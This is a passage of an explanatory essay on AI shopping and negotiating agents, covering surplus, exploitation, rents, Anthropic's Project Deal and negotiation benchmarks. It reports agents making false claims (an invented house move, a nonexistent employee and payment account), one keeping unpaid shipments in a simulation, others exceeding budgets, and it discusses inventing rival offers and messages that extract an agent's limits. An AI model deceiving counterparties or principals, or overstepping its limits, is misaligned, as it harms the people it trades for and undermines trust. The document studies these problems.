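# Exploitation, free-riding and misrepresentation in markets of AI agents

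## How AI agents trade, and the economics needed to follow them

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a large language model connected to tools, that takes actions such as making offers, sending messages and paying, with little or no human approval of each step. In a market, an agent buys, sells or negotiates for a person or firm, which economists call the principal. The principal receives what the agent buys and pays for it. Often only one side of a trade uses an agent. When both do, the two agents agree on terms that then apply to their principals.

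Economists have a well-developed theory of how people take advantage of each other in markets. Much of it depends on who knows what, and when, so it helps to go through one purchase step by step.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Ruth wants a second-hand desk chair and Karl has one to sell. The chair is worth 70 dollars to Ruth, so she would go without it rather than pay more. Selling it to her costs Karl 30 dollars, because he could otherwise sell it to a junk dealer for that much. Each of them has an AI agent.

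The purchase starts when Ruth tells her agent what she wants and that her limit is 70, and Karl tells his agent about the 30. Both leave a lot out. Ruth, for example, does not think to mention that she hates armrests. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which Claude models traded the belongings of the company's employees. There, this step was an interview of less than ten minutes, and the answers went into the written instructions for each person's agent. So each principal knows things their own agent does not, and neither side knows the other's limit.

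Ruth's agent then searches the listings, which contain what sellers chose to include, such as a photograph, an asking price and the words "good condition". Karl knows that the chair slowly sinks when someone sits on it, but his agent has this information only if he mentioned it. Ruth's agent may find a similar chair elsewhere without Karl or his agent being able to see that. Ruth cannot see which listings her agent skipped.

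The agents then exchange messages in ordinary language, and any message can reveal information useful to the other side. One buyer's agent in Project Deal advertised for a bicycle and said in the same post that it had up to $100 to spend (every participant had the same $100, so sellers might have guessed). The seller's agent wanted about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Messages can also be false for no commercial reason. Another agent excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place, which the agent it was dealing with had no way to check. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human on the internet.

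One agent offers a price and terms, and the other accepts, refuses or counters. If they agree on 50, neither learns the worst price the other would have accepted.

At least for now, the principal is involved again when it is time to pay. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one, and the approval leaves a record of what the user authorised. Ruth sees the total at this point, but not the cheaper chair that her agent passed over or whether Karl would have taken 40.

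Anything still hidden from the buyer comes out after delivery, if it ever does. Approving a payment does not guarantee that an order exists, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* relays advice to check the retailer's own confirmation. Ruth will discover within a day that the seat sinks. Other defects take years to show, and buyers of some services never discover them.

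### Dividing forty dollars

Ruth's 70 is her reservation price, the highest price a buyer would pay. Karl's is 30, the lowest a seller would accept. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal. The total gain from the trade is the surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost:

70 − 30 = 40

At a price *p*, Ruth gains 70 − *p* and Karl gains *p* − 30, so their gains total 40 at any price. At 50, they gain 20 each. At 65, Karl gains 35 and Ruth gains 5. As long as the sale goes through, the price only determines how the 40 is divided, and each extra dollar for one side comes from the other.

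Reservation prices can change. If Ruth's agent finds an equally good chair for 55, she has no reason to pay Karl more than 55, even though the chair is still worth 70 to her. The range of possible prices shrinks from 30–70 to 30–55, and Karl's best possible gain falls from 40 to 25. A seller therefore benefits when buyers' agents search badly.

Private information is anything relevant to a trade that one side knows and the other does not. Here that covers Ruth's 70, Karl's 30 and the sinking seat. It affects how the surplus divides, and it can also destroy the surplus. Suppose that Karl's agent gets to make a single final offer, and reckons that the buyer's limit could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. A price of *p* then sells with probability (100 − *p*)/100, and Karl's expected gain is

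(*p* − 30) × (100 − *p*) / 100

which is highest at *p* = 65. Ruth accepts and keeps 5. But a buyer with a limit of 60 would walk away from that offer, and a trade worth 30 in surplus would be lost. Nobody has lied in this story or made a mistake. Karl's agent simply cannot see the limit it is guessing at.

The last term is equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. Suppose both agents know both limits and each submits one sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the chair sells at the midpoint. If both submit 50, Karl's agent would lose the sale by asking for more and get him less money by asking for less. Ruth's agent would lose the sale by offering less and make her pay more by offering more, so 50 and 50 is an equilibrium. So is 65 and 65. An ask of 90 from Karl's agent and an offer of 10 from Ruth's is also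 an equilibrium, because neither agent can make the sale happen alone without accepting a price that loses its principal money. In that case the chair isn't sold, and the whole 40 gain from trade is lost.

An equilibrium is a prediction about where behaviour stays put. It can be unequal, or bad for everyone. Only experiments can show whether language models settle into the equilibria that theory predicts.

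### Two conflicts in one sale

Ruth's agent and Karl's agent are in conflict over the 40 dollars. That conflict is out in the open, and both principals expect it.

The other conflict is between each agent and its own principal. In its simplest form, the agent makes a mistake. Google Cloud introduces its payment protocol with the example of an agent that is sent to buy concert tickets and might buy 200 of them. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

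Incentives are harder to spot than errors. Suppose the firm that runs Ruth's agent earns 2 dollars on each completed purchase, and Karl's agent is asking 65. Accepting now gives Ruth a gain of 5. Holding out for 50 has, say, a 60% chance of success, and otherwise the chair goes to someone else. Holding out is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 to Ruth, so she would want her agent to wait. But it is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.20 to the firm, which is certain to earn 2 if the agent accepts now. An agent tuned to its operator's revenue therefore accepts 65, and Ruth may well be pleased, because all she sees is that she got the chair for less than her limit.

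When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout inside ChatGPT in 2025, it charged merchants a small fee of this kind on completed purchases. The company said the fee did not influence product results. It also said that, when ranking merchants selling the same product, it considered whether they had Instant Checkout enabled, and gave the user's experience as the reason. This shows where a shopper's interests could differ from those of the firm behind her agent, though it is not evidence of bias. OpenAI so far takes no cut of purchases through the newer ChatGPT Wallet, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

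The two conflicts also make each other worse. If Karl's side can find an offer that sways Ruth's agent without benefiting Ruth, it doesn't need to persuade her.

### What is in use in late 2026

Shopping agents that can pay are now on the market, but users keep close control over them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI plans to allow spending within limits that the user sets in advance later on. Walmart has gone a little further. Its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (21 October 2026) introduced Agent Profiles, a gateway for outside assistants and a set of terms for agents. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that customers can require approval of each transaction or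 set a spending limit, and can revoke an agent's access at any time.

Other sellers refuse purchases by AI agents. Amazon blocked purchases by Meta's agent Muse in September, according to the Polish news report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA*, which also dates the Canadian launch of Google's checkout inside its AI search and Gemini app to 4 November 2026. Engadget noted in November that Delta and United Airlines also bar agent purchases. Even if a shop doesn't object to agents, its fraud filters may block them, a problem Pogorelec (2026) raises in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*.

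Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will carry out $1.44 billion of US online retail purchases from start to finish in 2026. That is small compared with the $68.5 billion that Amazon's online stores took in the third quarter alone. Digiday also cites a survey by the identity firm Okta in which 31% of consumers thought it likely that they would let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

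Behind these products stand several protocols, which are shared formats that let one company's software deal with another's:

- The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects AI systems to outside data sources, as Vorniceanu (2026), in *The road to agentic commerce*, recounts.
- Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different vendors communicate, according to McConnon, in *AI shops, so you don’t drop*.
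- The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced on 16 September 2025, deals with proof of permission. Its core is the mandate, which Kaushik, the technology chief of the FIDO Alliance (an industry body for authentication standards), describes as a cryptographically signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to do.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI built with the payments company Stripe and released in 2025, gives agents and businesses a common language for completing a purchase.
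- The Universal Commerce Protocol lets an agent find a merchant's products, fill a cart, pay and track the order without custom software for that merchant, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, describes it.

These protocols can show who authorised what. A signed record that Ruth approved 65 dollars for a chair will settle an argument about whether she approved it, but it doesn't show whether 65 dollars was a good price or whether the chair sinks.

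AI agents already act on both sides of a sale in at least one live system. When a shopper finds a product in Gemini, Google's assistant calls up Walmart's own shopping agent, which takes over in a window inside Gemini. The description mentions only this handover, with no haggling between the agents. Walmart says these integrations are in "very early days", according to Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*. Walmart also promises to show agents the same prices as people, according to the Polish report.

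Project Deal is more informative about actual bargaining than Microsoft's simulated marketplace because its goods were real. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let their agents trade on the messaging service Slack for a week, with no human sign-off on any deal. In the run that counted, the agents listed over 500 items and closed 186 deals for a little over $4,000. Three parallel runs were for study only. In two of these, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one.

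The stronger model got better terms. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run.

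The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, and every agent was a Claude model, so the dollar figures may not hold in other markets. Nobody complained because a seller who gets $38 for a bike has nothing to compare that price with, which is probably true in other markets too.

### How this differs from trade between people

Some of the differences are a matter of scale. A person can haggle with a handful of sellers in an afternoon, while an agent can write to all of them at once. That ought to help buyers, since searching costs them less. It also means that a bad policy can run through a great many deals before anyone looks. (Anthropic adds in a footnote that running a market without human checks is not how it thinks agents should be deployed.)

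This problem is worse when many buyers use copies of the same agent. A phrase that gets an extra 5 dollars out of one human buyer earns Karl 5 dollars, but if it works on a popular shopping agent, it works on every copy until somebody fixes the model. Over 10,000 sales, he makes an extra 50,000 dollars.

The agents on opposite sides may also share a model, as all of them did in the Opus-only runs of Project Deal. Karl's side could then rehearse the negotiation against a near-duplicate of Ruth's agent, which no human bargainer has been able to do. Agents that share a model may also react to the same news in the same way at the same time, even if their owners are unconnected, so a market that appears to have many independent decision-makers can in effect have only two or three.

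An AI agent can escape a bad reputation more easily than a human trader can, because software can open a new account, or fifty, in seconds. This is part of why card networks such as Mastercard require agents to register.

Finally, an agent's bargaining position is written down rather than kept in someone's head. Ruth's limit of 70 is in her agent's instructions, and a clever message from the other side might get the agent to reveal it, or might slip in new instructions. An investigator can also read afterwards what a principal ordered. It is unclear how much these orders matter. In Project Deal, sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction had no statistically significant effect.

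### Ways of taking value

The sale of Karl's chair can illustrate most of the main ways to take value without giving it back. Karl's agent exploits Ruth's when it notices that hers always gives in after the third refusal, and holds out for 69. It misrepresents the chair's history when it writes that Karl paid 60 for it last month, though he found it in the street. Karl can keep quiet about quality that Ruth can't see, as he does with the seat, and a repairer can bill her for a part the chair never needed. Karl can also steer Ruth's agent by wording the listing so that it ranks his chair first, whatever the chair is like. In a larger market, a trader can manipulate the price others rely on by placing orders meant only to move it. An agent free-rides when it relies on product tests that other buyers paid for and never contributes to one. Finally, Karl can use false identities to pose as rival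 bidders and satisfied customers.

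## Exploitation: when a gain is unfair and when it is only a good bargain

Karl's agent sells the chair for 69 because it has learned that Ruth's agent always gives in after the third refusal. Whether this is exploitation depends on which meaning of the word is used. Philosophers use it to mean a kind of wrong, and game theorists use it to mean taking advantage of a weakness in a strategy. Economists mostly talk about rents, which are gains that competition would have removed.

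### Taking unfair advantage

In moral philosophy, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) sets aside cases nobody condemns, such as a chess player attacking a gap in the opponent's defence.

Some exploitation is plainly harmful. A con artist who takes Ruth's money for a chair that doesn't exist leaves her worse off than if they had never met. Philosophers spend more time on exploitation that benefits both sides, because it is harder to say what is wrong with it. In their stock example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both parties gain, since she values her life more than the $1,000, yet the seller seems to have wronged her. If so, the wrong must be that she got less than a fair deal would have given her. This explanation is incomplete without an account of what a fair deal is. An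 earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation reports Richard Arneson's complaint that there will be as many accounts of exploitation as there are theories of fair treatment.

Alan Wertheimer defines a fair price as what the item would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side knows more than the other or is under undue pressure. John Locke had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a famine than in Ostend, since that was the going rate in Dunkirk. But he thought it unjust for a merchant who normally sells anchors for 100 pounds to charge 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress, because that price depends on the captain's particular trouble.

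Wertheimer's conditions may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that information costs money to acquire, and that people such as professors charge for it without wronging anyone. Profiting from pressure can also be fair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, but the seller hasn't mistreated her. Since it is fair to profit from some ignorance and some pressure, Wertheimer's account needs a further theory to determine how much.

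John Roemer defines exploitation in terms of who owns what. On his account, one group exploits another if the second would do better by leaving society with a specified share of its assets, and the first would then do worse. He also requires that the first group dominate the second, though he admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of dominance. If good AI agents count among the assets, people with poor agents might well do better by leaving with an equal share of the good ones. The fault would then lie in how agents are distributed, whatever happens in any single bargain. Critics reply that exploitation doesn't require a bad distribution. A rescuer who demands a stranded traveller's entire net worth seems to exploit her even if her own poor planning left her stranded.

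For Benjamin Ferguson, an unfair gain is exploitation only if the person who gains also believes that it wrongs the other party, or is negligent in not believing it. He thinks most transactions are probably a little unfair to one side, but usually nobody knows which side, so nobody is to blame. Delegation makes the belief condition hard to apply. Karl may never read the messages his agent used to get 69, and it is unclear whether a language model has beliefs of the kind Ferguson means.

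### Exploitability in games

Game theorists measure something that has nothing to do with fairness. Take a strategy that a player follows without ever adapting, and suppose the opponent knows it and responds as well as possible. The strategy's exploitability is how much more the opponent then wins, on average, than it could have won against perfect play. For a two-player game in which one side's winnings are the other side's losses,

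exploitability of *s* = (the opponent's best average winnings against *s*) − (the opponent's winnings if both play perfectly)

In rock-paper-scissors the last term is zero. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner a dollar, and one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent's average winnings per round are:

- with rock: 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0
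- with paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- with scissors: −0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time, so the strategy's exploitability is $0.25 a round. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every response to that strategy earns nothing on average.

Taking advantage of the rock player by always playing paper is risky, though, because anyone who switches to scissors then wins a dollar a round. The rock player may also take a while to notice the exploitation. The average loss over 20 rounds is 5 dollars, which could be ordinary bad luck, but over 1,000 rounds it grows to about 250 dollars, which is too much for luck to explain.

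Ruth's agent has the same kind of weakness. Suppose it offers 40, then 50, then 60, and pays 69 after the third refusal. An opponent that knows this refuses three times and gains 39 of the 40 dollars of surplus. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, both sides lose if the sale falls through, so there is no single "perfect play" result to measure Ruth's loss against, and one has to choose a baseline. Compared with an even split at 50, she loses 19 dollars. Forbidding her agent to pay more than 31 would make it much harder to exploit, but then she would rarely get a chair.

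*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models by having each one bargain with a simulated counterparty instead of another model. The counterparty follows fixed rules for opening, conceding and walking away, and its type is hidden from the model under test. Because the researchers knew the rules, they could calculate the best possible response and measure how far each model fell short of it. They ran 13 agents through 1,800 negotiations each. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won.

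### Rents

A rent here is the part of a party's gain that exists because it faces too little competition or knows something the other side doesn't. Suppose chairs like Karl's normally sell for $55, but his is the only one Ruth can get this week. If he sells it for $65, $10 of his $35 gain is a rent from market power.

Either side can earn rents from information. If Karl's agent knew that Ruth's limit was 70, it could hold out for 69 and leave her 1. In the earlier example it had to guess, so it asked for 65 and she kept 5. Ruth gets the extra 4 because Karl's agent can't see her limit, and nobody would say that she exploited Karl.

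Some economists have used "exploitation" to mean a specific kind of underpayment. Under a 1933 definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, employers exploit a worker, or any other input, when they pay less than its marginal net product, which is what the last unit of it adds to output after other costs. If a worker adds 20 dollars an hour and earns 15, the shortfall is 5 dollars an hour. This definition rules out exploitation under perfect competition. Some people consider that a flaw, because it settles by definition whether exploitation can occur in competitive markets. The definition's advantage is that it gives a number without requiring a moral argument.

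### One price and three benchmarks

If Ruth paid 65 for the chair, whether she got an equivalent return depends on what we compare the price with. Suppose again that no other chair is available to her this week.

| Benchmark | If such chairs normally sell for 55 | If they normally sell for 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | Ruth paid 10 too much | Ruth paid 3 too little |
| Equal split of the surplus (a price of 50) | Ruth paid 15 too much | Ruth paid 15 too much |
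| No deal | Ruth is 5 better off | Ruth is 5 better off |

In the right-hand column, the competitive price makes Karl the one who got a poor deal, while the equal split still favours Ruth's complaint.

The no-deal comparison is very lenient. Any trade that both sides knowingly accept passes, including the $1,000 bottle of water. The test is stricter when there are alternatives. If Ruth could have bought another chair for 55, walking away from Karl was worth 15 to her, and paying him 65 left her 10 worse off than no deal with him. The better her agent is at finding alternatives, the more a deal must give her to pass.

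Few current theories of exploitation rely on an equal split of the gains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the desert example to explain why. Suppose the hiker values her life at $1 million. She gains $999,000 from the water and the seller gains about $1,000, or 0.1% of the surplus. If fairness required equal shares, the hiker would be exploiting the seller, which is implausible.

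The competitive price works as a standard for both the hiker and Locke's captain, since water and anchors have ordinary prices elsewhere. It is less useful for one-off goods with no ordinary price, such as the bag of 19 ping-pong balls that an agent sold in Project Deal, the Anthropic trial from the previous section. For these goods, the nearest substitute is the price the same item would have sold for if someone else had done the bargaining. The trial's setup could show this price.

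### Project Deal: the same goods with different agents

Anthropic ran the real market and its three study copies at the same time, with the same people, belongings and instructions. Two of the four markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, and the other two mixed it with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Agents took turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Participants learned how the markets differed only after they had filled in a survey about the results.

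The clearest comparison comes from 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other. They sold for $3.64 more on average through Opus. For example, a lab-grown ruby started at $60 through Opus, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Through Haiku, the same ruby started at $40 and a buyer negotiated it down to $35.

The figures in the previous section, $2.68 more for Opus as a seller and $2.45 less as a buyer, come from a regression on all 782 deals that compares prices for the same item across markets. Both effects are statistically significant at the 5% level. Buyers with the weaker agent therefore paid extra equal to about 12% of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell through Opus, though this result narrowly missed significance.

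Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression's $2.45 estimate of the effect of the buyer's model. Much of the gap probably reflects which items the two groups bought, so $2.45 is the better estimate of how much more a buyer pays when using a weaker agent. Even that may be too high, because the agents chose their own trades, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

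The evidence that people failed to notice is weaker than the evidence for the price gap. Opus users rated their satisfaction with deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. The 17-to-11 preference for Opus results could also be chance, since 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer them for the result to pass the usual test of significance. A moderate preference for Opus could therefore have gone undetected. The near-identical fairness ratings are also hard to interpret. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so a mix of deals strongly unfair in each direction would also average about 4.

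Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sellers' prices and no detectable effect on their chances of a sale, and aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic doesn't think the agents were bad at following instructions. One employee asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

Another limit, besides the small group of volunteers, is that only the first all-Opus market was real. Nobody paid the higher prices that Haiku's buyers agreed to or handed over a ruby for $35. People were judging hypothetical deals, and they might have looked more closely if they had actually lost money.

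### What a weak agent costs in simulated sales

Zhu, Sun and colleagues studied the same question in simulation before Project Deal, in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). They collected 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses, and used 50 in the main experiment. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, as estimated by GPT-4o. The buyer's agent opened, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family each played both roles against every model, including themselves. They negotiated at five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

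The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues measured this by comparing 39 deals that all the pairings had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent. Buyers with a weak agent paid about 1% to 2% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer facing the same seller, and sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the price, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. If a product costs the seller 80 dollars and normally sells for 100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from 20 dollars to 6. Houses probably dominate the averages because they cost much more than phones.

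Some of the losses came from weaknesses that any opponent could use. Sellers' agents often asked early on for the buyer's budget. Buyers' agents had instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, but many did. The seller then aimed for that figure even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted. Buyers with a generous budget also tended to take the first price within it, so users with more money to spend got smaller discounts on the same products.

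A few agents broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5%. A buyer who pays more than the product is worth to them, or a seller who accepts less than cost, would have been better off with no deal. Such a deal is harmful in the philosophers' sense, whether or not the other agent did anything unfair.

An agent can get the best prices without making the most profit. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few deals as a seller. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit.

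### Newer models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations with newer models than Zhu and colleagues used, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The game is different, so this isn't a direct replication. A supplier and a retailer have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. Each unit costs the supplier 30 dollars and sells in the shop for 60.

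When two OpenAI models bargained with each other, the stronger one again did better. GPT-5.2 kept about 62% of the surplus when it sold to a copy of itself and 65% when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, it kept only 48%. Using the weaker model therefore cost sellers more than buyers, as in the 2025 study. In Project Deal, sellers and buyers lost about the same amount by using a weaker model.

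The pattern is less consistent across companies. When Liang and Xu matched the three companies' top models with one another, Gemini-3-Pro did best in both roles, and Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller. They conclude that the advantage Anthropic found for stronger models does not carry over from one company's models to another's. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that general ability isn't the only thing that matters, because they never paired a top model with a smaller one from a different company. They also tested no Claude models.

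Instructions mattered a lot here, unlike in Project Deal. Each agent's prompt gave a number for how quickly a deal lost value with every round of delay, and both sides could see both numbers. These numbers had by far the largest effect on who got what of any factor the experiment varied, though all the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation. The two results are compatible because an order to be aggressive changes an agent's tone, while an agent that loses little by waiting has a real reason to hold out and its opponent knows this.

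The models also gained less from a strong bargaining position than theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the seller was more impatient, buyers got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. An agent trained only for profit might press its advantage further, and the gaps between agents would then be larger than those measured so far.

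Better models have almost stopped accepting deals that lose money. The oldest group in Liang and Xu produced such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the top models in none when each bargained with a copy of itself. But they still divide the gains unevenly. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models run a simulated business for a year, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range with suppliers and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. A model that accepted every supplier's first quote would have kept 50%. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so a user who only checked that purchases went through would see no difference between the models.

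The loss can also grow with the item's price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller fell from 55% on the cheapest items to 45% on the most expensive, while o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% across the price range.

Extra software narrows some of these gaps. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate cases from business-school courses, with and without modules that track the other side's preferences and plan each round. The modules helped weaker models most. On cases with several issues to settle, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth place to seventh. A bad bargaining result may therefore be due as much to how a firm set up its agent as to the model itself.

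### When both sides gain and nobody notices

Suppose Ruth's agent always pays 60 dollars for chairs that a better agent would get for 50. Each purchase still leaves her 10 dollars better off, and no agent lies to her or hides a defect. She never learns that she could have paid 10 dollars less. Is anyone exploiting her?

This is arguably ordinary bargaining. Ruth gains from every deal, and she could have bought a better agent, hired a person or negotiated for herself. People differ in how well they negotiate, and we don't normally expect a good negotiator to hand back the difference. An equal split can't be the standard either, given what it implies about the hiker.

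Philosophers call a more general version of this argument the non-worseness claim. If Karl is free not to sell to Ruth, and a sale would benefit both, with full consent and no harm to others, then selling on lopsided terms cannot be morally worse than not selling. It would be odd to blame him for giving her 10 dollars of benefit when nobody would blame him for giving her none. Most theorists of exploitation reject the claim because it would also excuse people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

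The first argument against the deal is that Ruth's agent has the same weakness in every negotiation, so her losses add up. A human buyer who gets a bad price from one seller may get a good one from the next. If Ruth spent 10,000 dollars a year through her agent, the 2% penalty in the 2025 simulations would cost her about 200 dollars, and the 12% from Project Deal about 1,200.

Ruth's ignorance matters even more. She would refuse a chair at 75, but she doesn't know that she could have had it for 50. She could have chosen a better agent only if she could tell which agents were better, and a satisfied customer has no reason to switch, so competition between agents does little to help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of ignorance as a possible reason for the state to intervene even in a deal that benefits both sides, because the person might well choose differently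 if she knew.

I would judge whether the price is unfair separately from whether the seller is to blame. By Wertheimer's standard, a price that is higher only because the buyer's agent bargains badly looks unfair, because at his competitive price neither side can profit from the other's poor decision-making. Locke's captain also paid more than other customers for the same anchor. But this doesn't necessarily mean that Karl exploited Ruth. If he told his agent to get a good price and had no idea that hers was weak, Ferguson's condition isn't met, and Karl isn't comparable to a merchant who can see that the ship is in distress.

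That defence gets weaker as people learn about the gap. Suppose Karl's agent works out which model it is dealing with and asks for more when it recognises a weak one. Then Karl is setting the price by the buyer's weakness, much as Locke's merchant did. Or suppose a marketplace supplies both agents, knows from its own tests that buyers with the cheaper agent pay 12% more, and earns a commission on the sale price. The marketplace then profits from a disadvantage its customers don't know about, even if neither agent lies.

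## Misreporting wants, costs and limits

Nobody says anything false in that last case, but Karl's agent could also get more for the chair by falsely telling Ruth's agent that another buyer has offered 60 dollars. If Ruth's agent believes this and raises its offer from 50 to 61 dollars, Ruth pays Karl 11 dollars more because of the false claim.

A misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement or report. It is strategic when an agent chooses it for its effect on the outcome. Economists use the idea broadly. In their models, a buyer who would pay up to 70 but bids 55 is misreporting her value, even though a bid doesn't assert anything.

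### Lies, mistakes and bluffs

Many of the false things AI agents write are mistakes rather than strategy. For example, Karl's agent might misread his notes and give the wrong width for the chair. Such mistakes should hurt Karl about as often as they help him.

Language models also make things up for no apparent reason, like the agent in Project Deal that claimed to be moving house. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for a month, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Aicentral's *AI Runs the Store* says the agent reported a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and told customers to pay into an account it had invented. The shop would earn nothing from those payments, so it is hard to read the false payment instructions as a trick.

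An agent can also gain by staying silent. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that, in one business simulation, Claude Mythos Preview kept extra shipments it hadn't paid for. Keeping them requires no false statement. In the usual legal view, exaggeration doesn't either. Lawyers call a claim like "the nicest chair in town" puffery, because it gives Ruth no fact to check.

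The bluff about one's limit is harder to classify. Ruth's agent writes "she can't go above 50" when her limit is 70. The agent says this falsehood to get a lower price, so it is strategic misrepresentation by the definition above. Many people nevertheless accept it. Albert Carr, in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), compared business to poker, where players deceive each other within rules that everyone knows. The American Bar Association makes a similar allowance for lawyers. Its Model Rule 4.1 forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, but under the official comment, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as such statements, by the accepted conventions of negotiation.

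A rival offer is different because it either exists or doesn't. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a tenant could sue a landlord who had allegedly invented another tenant's offer to push up the rent.

Carr's comparison works only if both sides know they are playing a game. Critics pointed out that customers and employees often haven't agreed to play. The objection applies with some force to Ruth, who asked an app to find her a chair and may not know that sellers' agents bluff. Her agent might know this, but it might also take "I can't go below 60" literally and walk away.

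### What would show that a falsehood was strategic

Calling a falsehood strategic need not attribute a motive to the software that wrote it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like intent. "Strategic" can likewise describe an agent's falsehoods when they vary with what the agent can gain from them.

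A researcher can test this with an experiment. Suppose Karl's agent invents a rival offer in 30 of 100 negotiations. The researcher runs the negotiations again with the price fixed in advance, so that the claim can't earn anything. If the count stays near 30, the agent has a habit of making up buyers. If it drops to 2, the agent invents offers mainly when they could raise the price. The researcher can also have the same agent buy instead of sell. A strategic agent would then stop inventing rival buyers and start inventing offers of cheaper chairs from other sellers.

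The researcher also has to show that the agent had access to the truth, for example in its record of every message it received. Asking the agent privately how many offers it has would help rule out confusion. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan to deceive in that text is strong evidence of intent. The absence of a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, since written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

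### Why free claims tell so little

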